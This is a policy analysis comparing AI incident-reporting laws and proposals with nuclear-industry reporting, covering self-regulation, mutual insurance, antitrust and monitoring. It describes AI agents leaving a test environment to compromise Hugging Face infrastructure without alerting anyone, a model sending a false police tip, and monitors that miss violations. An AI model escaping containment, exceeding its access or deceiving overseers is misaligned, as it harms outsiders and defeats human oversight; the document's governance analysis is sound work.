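Other proposals give the main role to industry. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI companies' expertise and resources to reduce risks without overburdening the companies. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

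Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) urges AI companies to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj cites an AI system that hacked an Australian government healthcare website as a warning sign, and fears that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a water system.

Bhardwaj calls AI companies "hostages of one another", echoing Rees's account of the nuclear industry, but the phrase covers two opposing pressures. If one reckless company could ruin the reputation of all, the others have a reason to restrain it. Bhardwaj also warns that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This second pressure was much weaker among nuclear utilities, which were not racing to release new products.

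In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it insures. Members would share the cost of one another's accidents, which would give each a financial reason to restrain the others. The insurer would set standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. The authors argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

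*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by the same three authors, cites as a precedent the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers AI insurance, so the proposal is closely related to the company's business.

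### Whether one accident would hurt every company

These proposals depend on an accident at one AI company having consequences for the others. Trout (2025) supports this with nuclear history in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The major nuclear accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements abroad, including in Germany and Switzerland. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly predicts that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation.

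One objection is that AI companies compete for customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did. In 1979, most American utilities had local monopolies, so they could not gain many customers from another utility's accident. If one AI company's model caused serious harm, some of its customers would probably move to a competitor. Governments might also protect the AI industry if they considered it vital to the economy or national security. Trout thinks such protection is increasingly likely and would weaken companies' incentive to take care.

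The reply is that a large enough disaster would bring new rules and public hostility to the whole industry. This seems right for an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but less so for the minor incidents that would make up most reports. A company might even benefit from a rival's embarrassing but limited failure.

Shared exposure also creates a free-rider problem. A company that skimps on safety keeps the savings, but the whole industry suffers if its model causes a disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give them a reason to monitor each other.

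Nuclear history gives only limited support for this idea. Congress added a similar arrangement to the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, but utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout also doubts that shared liability would be enough, partly because companies would pay only after a disaster. Trout proposes that the law require insurance for catastrophic risks in a way that encourages the largest developers to form a mutual insurer.

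The evidence that a mutual would improve safety is suggestive but thin. The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and ties their premiums to INPO's ratings. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, covered plants' liability to the public before Three Mile Island and did not prevent the accident. Trout sees this as a sign that mutuals are better at solving collective problems. But NEIL arrived at about the same time as INPO and stricter regulation, so their effects are hard to separate. In addition, NEIL mainly covers damage and lost output at its members' own plants, whereas an AI mutual would have to price catastrophic harm to other people.

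Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), that market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still could not verify what their customers were doing. The paper recommends a federal AI incident database modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system rather than on nuclear practice.

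### Trade secrets and antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, so even companies that want a safer industry may hesitate to describe their failures to competitors. A Lawfare essay argues that AI companies will keep sacrificing safety at the margin until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, suggests a partial solution. Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter does not rule out later enforcement, but makes it much less likely.

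General guidance on collaboration between competitors is less settled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines from 2000 and later, in February 2026, sought comments on new guidance, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle to sharing incident information than to other forms of cooperation. Warning a rival about a new jailbreak does not raise prices or restrict output. An agreement to delay new models until an industry insurer approved them could do both and would need clearer legal protection. Trout suggests that a government insurance mandate could provide that protection.

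Trade secrets are a harder problem. A utility reveals little of commercial value when it reports a broken pump, because another company made the pump and many plants use it. An AI developer explaining why a model misbehaved may have to describe how it trained the model or how the safeguards work. Developers could withhold those details and share only an attack and its result, but the report might then omit the root cause, which is often the most useful part of a nuclear report.

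It may help to separate what companies tell each other from what they tell the government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as distinct tools. It warns that conflating them could produce mechanisms that are too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The nuclear industry similarly separates reports to the NRC from lessons shared through INPO. But the Forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in keeping their mandatory reports narrow.

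### The need for a regulator

The Peach Bottom case showed that INPO is a poor precedent for self-regulation without a strong regulator. Trout argues that the NRC's power to revoke licences remains important when peer pressure fails, and cites research suggesting that the threat of tougher regulation helps keep INPO effective. On this view, the Frontier Model Forum still has "a very long way to go" to resemble INPO. The Lawfare essay notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Forum, but that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

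Self-regulation can also fail because too few companies take part. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by someone who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, warns that weak arrangements can decay into trade associations or nonbinding standards. The board can overrule Meta's content decisions, but it has not attracted industry-wide participation.

Advocates of industry bodies can reasonably reply that companies can start before legislation is passed, and that voluntary work can improve the rules that follow. Bhardwaj accepts that government regulation remains essential, and Simpson and colleagues address regulators as well as industry, so neither proposes self-regulation as a complete substitute.

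*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body under government supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Google adopted this structure in its June 2026 framework for federal AI governance. Such a body would have legal backing that INPO lacks, although the design comes from finance.

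### How similar the risks are

Ortega justifies borrowing from nuclear power by arguing that both technologies could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason to want an incident system for AI, but it does not show that the nuclear design would work, because equally severe harms can arise in different ways. The reactor rules in 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 mostly concern failed equipment, human error and natural hazards, while the NRC has separate rules for security events such as sabotage. Most of Ortega's AI examples involve malicious users, who can change their methods once a safeguard stops them.

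*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, weapons and power. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. They add that experts disagree about its risks and that it changes quickly and unpredictably.

Some of these criticisms matter less for incident reporting, because many of the works concern international treaties, where one country must detect what another is hiding. A domestic reporting law applies to known companies, which a government can require to keep records and admit inspectors. Rapid change and disagreement about risk remain serious problems, because the NRC's triggers depend on engineers having agreed beforehand on what must work.

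Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious policies seem possible. This defense is persuasive for much of the literature, but it gives less support to Ortega, who justifies each part of the proposal by its resemblance to existing rules. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer similarity.

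## Current AI reporting rules compared with the nuclear rules

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to report some safety incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Whether an incident must be reported under these laws depends mostly on how much harm it caused, whereas under the nuclear rules it depends mostly on the condition of the plant.

### The state laws

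California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act copies most of its language. Under both laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or from someone altering or stealing them;
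- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

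Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has suffered harm, so it is the closest either law comes to covering precursors.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

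The reports can be very short. They give the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Every LER must also explain the cause and the corrective actions, but neither law requires developers to do so. New York could add this later, because its Act lets the new office that will run the scheme consider further requirements, including on information after an incident. New York can fine large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they don't face these fines.

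Both states can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal document and then failed to meet its standards would be violating state law. Otherwise voluntary federal guidance could become legally binding this way.

### The EU and federal rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

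The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. It must send a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

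The United States has no equivalent federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data, but many AI incidents involve neither. Members of Congress have proposed reporting duties, including in an AI Incident Reporting Act, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December 2026. One bill would cover attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

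The White House has moved faster, though without a reporting statute. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process was unfinished as of early November.

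The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition applies whether or not the incident affects an outsider. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

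| | US nuclear plants | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed plant conditions, failures and safety system activations | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same as California | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Significant uninstructed action that compromises controls |
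| Deadline | Call within 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report within 60 days of discovery | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Act: no undue delay; code: 2 to 15 days | None that binds |
| Near misses | Many | Only some deception by models | Same as California | Not on their own; the code asks for related near-miss data | Yes |
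| Training and internal use | Covers reactors at any power level, including shut down | Yes, if the event meets the trigger | Same as California | Uncertain before a model's release | Yes; this is the main subject |
| Publicity | NRC publishes the written reports | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No routine publication | Encourages public sharing |
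| Follow-up | Corrective actions in each report; inspections; notices to other plants | State must review reports but need not investigate | Same, with power to add reporting requirements | Root-cause analysis under the code; no compulsory outside investigation | Root-cause analysis and stronger containment before agents restart |

The federal guidance comes closest of the four to the nuclear rules in what it covers, but it has the least legal force.

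### Two incidents from 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

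The officials' reading is understandable. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only remaining trigger is deception. The agents reportedly seemed to know that they were exceeding the scope of the test and carried on without alerting anyone. It is debatable whether silence counts as a deceptive technique, and the state would also have had to find that the catastrophic risk was materially greater. New York's law has the same triggers, so it probably would not have covered the breach either.

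*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An agent that escaped without causing harm would fall outside the Act's definition, which requires one of the listed harms. A nuclear-style rule would cover both the breach and the harmless escape, because containment failed in both.

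California may tighten its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, whose broader bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, said that settling for a narrower law had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

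In the second incident, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. The tip almost certainly fell outside both state laws because it caused no death or injury, but it fits the federal definition of a control incident well, since the guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

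Even if the strictest deadline in the table had applied, the police would have spent all of August not knowing that the tip was false. Anthropic would have had to call within an hour of discovering the tip in September, but a deadline that starts at discovery limits only the time between discovery and disclosure, which was the shorter part of this delay.

Nuclear deadlines also start at discovery, but routine tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. If staff test a pump monthly and the test works, the limit is about a month. The equivalent for AI would be a deadline for reviewing what agents did. For example, if developers had been required to check the records within a week of every test with internet access, they might have caught the false tip by early August.

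### What could count as a safety function

The NRC's broadest trigger works because engineers agreed beforehand on the jobs a plant must always be able to do. A comparable list for AI agents might include keeping an agent inside its permitted environment, limiting its access to systems and data, detecting when it goes out of bounds, and stopping it. The federal guidance already recommends safeguards for each of these, including giving agents only the access their task requires, restricting network connections to an approved list where possible, and building ways to terminate an agent quickly.

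Developers would then report any event or condition that could have prevented one of these functions. Staff would check whether the network restriction was on, the monitor was running and the stop command worked. They would not have to make the predictions that the OECD's definition of a hazard requires.

This trigger would also be simpler to apply than the federal one. Under the guidance, an action counts as instructed, and so falls outside the definition, if an attacker directed the agent to take it. Staff may therefore need to find out who caused the behaviour before they can classify it. The NRC's safety-function trigger doesn't make this distinction, and an AI version could also cover a safeguard that failed under attack.

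Monitoring is the hardest function to define. Engineers can measure whether a pump delivers enough water, but a monitor can run normally and still miss violations. If it catches 95 out of 100 violations that testers plant, someone has to decide whether it is working. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing because there is so much data. Redundancy may therefore be weaker than it looks, because a monitor and the model it watches could share a blind spot if their training is similar. That would be a common-cause failure, which the nuclear rules single out.

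### What could replace technical specifications

Both state laws require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The framework resembles a set of operating limits, and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But because developers write their own frameworks, they have an incentive to promise little, as they would under Ortega's proposal.

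A better substitute would be a short set of limits for each type of test, under rules that apply to every developer. The limits would cover which systems an agent may reach, what monitoring must be running, and how long the test may continue if a safeguard fails. If monitoring stopped, for instance, staff might have one hour to restore it or shut the agents down, and they would have to report any test that ran past the hour. The first limits for AI would be partly arbitrary because they could not draw on decades of failure data, as nuclear limits can, but even an arbitrary limit makes it clear when a report is due.

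This is harder for AI because developers replace their models within months, while a nuclear plant's licence covers largely the same reactor for decades. A monitor that works on one model may fail on the next, and a rise in reports could reflect worse models, heavier use or better detection. It would therefore be sensible to write the limits mainly for networks, permissions, logs and shutdown controls, which change more slowly than models, and to require developers to retest their monitors on each new model. Regulators would also need to know how many agent runs each company had carried out, since ten incidents in a thousand runs is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

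### Who would detect the events

According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of these sources is equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors. Anyone can report an incident to the California and New York offices, but those offices have to review only developers' reports.

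An outside victim may also be unable to tell whose agent caused the damage. Under the federal guidance, developers should set up channels for receiving such reports and work with independent auditors. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas that still need work.

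### The number of reports

In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways outside experts considered problematic (nuclear-news, *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). By comparison, US nuclear plants filed about 4,900 licensee event reports (LERs) in 1981 and now file only a few hundred a year.

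The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. An LER describes an event that a licensee has already judged reportable, while the AI figure counts cases still under investigation, some of them from exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's screening gives a better idea of how many cases might remain. In August its monitors flagged about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. At that rate, reviewers would see about 2,600 a year from one company, roughly half the 1981 total for the whole nuclear industry. A regulator with enough staff could handle that number, and many of the cases would presumably turn out to be harmless.

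The greater worry is that the screening may dismiss serious events. INPO checked every dismissed LER a second time, but that would be impossible with nearly 100,000 transcripts a week. An outside auditor could check a random sample instead, but it would have to be large. If a sample of 3,000 dismissed transcripts contained no serious event, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all dismissed transcripts contained one. Almost 100 serious events a week could still be missed.

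Developers could report failures of a safety function individually and send periodic counts of lesser events. The nuclear rules similarly require less detail for many invalid activations.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations, most of which have a counterpart in nuclear practice. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to make plans to fix what failed, and someone would check that they had carried out the plans and share the lessons across the industry. That combines the corrective actions in an LER with INPO's follow-up visits.

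Two of GovAI's proposals address problems more specific to AI. One is for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its source, and the other is for rules on what data developers must preserve. Nuclear investigators can usually inspect a damaged pump, but an AI developer can delete an agent's logs or never record them. The remaining proposal is to test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.

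The recommendations would fill most of the gaps in the table. The near-miss proposal is the weakest, because its scope depends on how a law defines "near miss". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, uses the everyday definition. That definition is reasonable for research, but as a legal trigger it could cover almost any successful jailbreak or almost none, depending on who judges what could have caused harm.

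### Objections to wider reporting

Satya Thallam, a policy adviser, has argued that the testing failures were ordinary security lapses. Good evidence supports this view. Johnson cites cybersecurity experts who say this summer's test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. The federal guidance also builds on existing cybersecurity standards. If Thallam is right, developers may need better security more urgently than a new theory of AI incidents.

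Reporting would still be necessary. The nuclear rules cover many ordinary lapses, such as missed tests and badly written procedures, because these can disable an important safeguard. The guidance tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a mistake that once went unnoticed may now lead to a breach.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. A company's lawyers may therefore want its reports to contain as little as possible. The 2024 IAPS paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours that would protect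 companies from liability arising from their participation.

If a broad safe harbour also protected companies from claims by the people an incident harmed, a careless developer could use reporting to avoid liability. The NRC offers a narrower kind of leniency, often declining to issue a formal notice for a minor violation that the licensee found itself and is correcting. An AI regulator could similarly waive or reduce penalties for problems that a developer reported promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. Companies would still fear lawsuits, but the regulator would usually treat those that reported better than those that kept quiet.

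Reports can also reveal weaknesses to attackers. A detailed account of how an agent escaped might help someone else repeat the escape, especially if other developers use the same software. California requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and similar risks before passing a report to other parts of government, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion. Both states also withhold the reports from the public, and their annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. This protects against attackers, but another developer could not use such a summary to check its own systems for the same flaw, the way an engineer can use the part numbers in an LER. Neither law requires the state to send developers a confidential technical warning, which could include the details they need without making them public.
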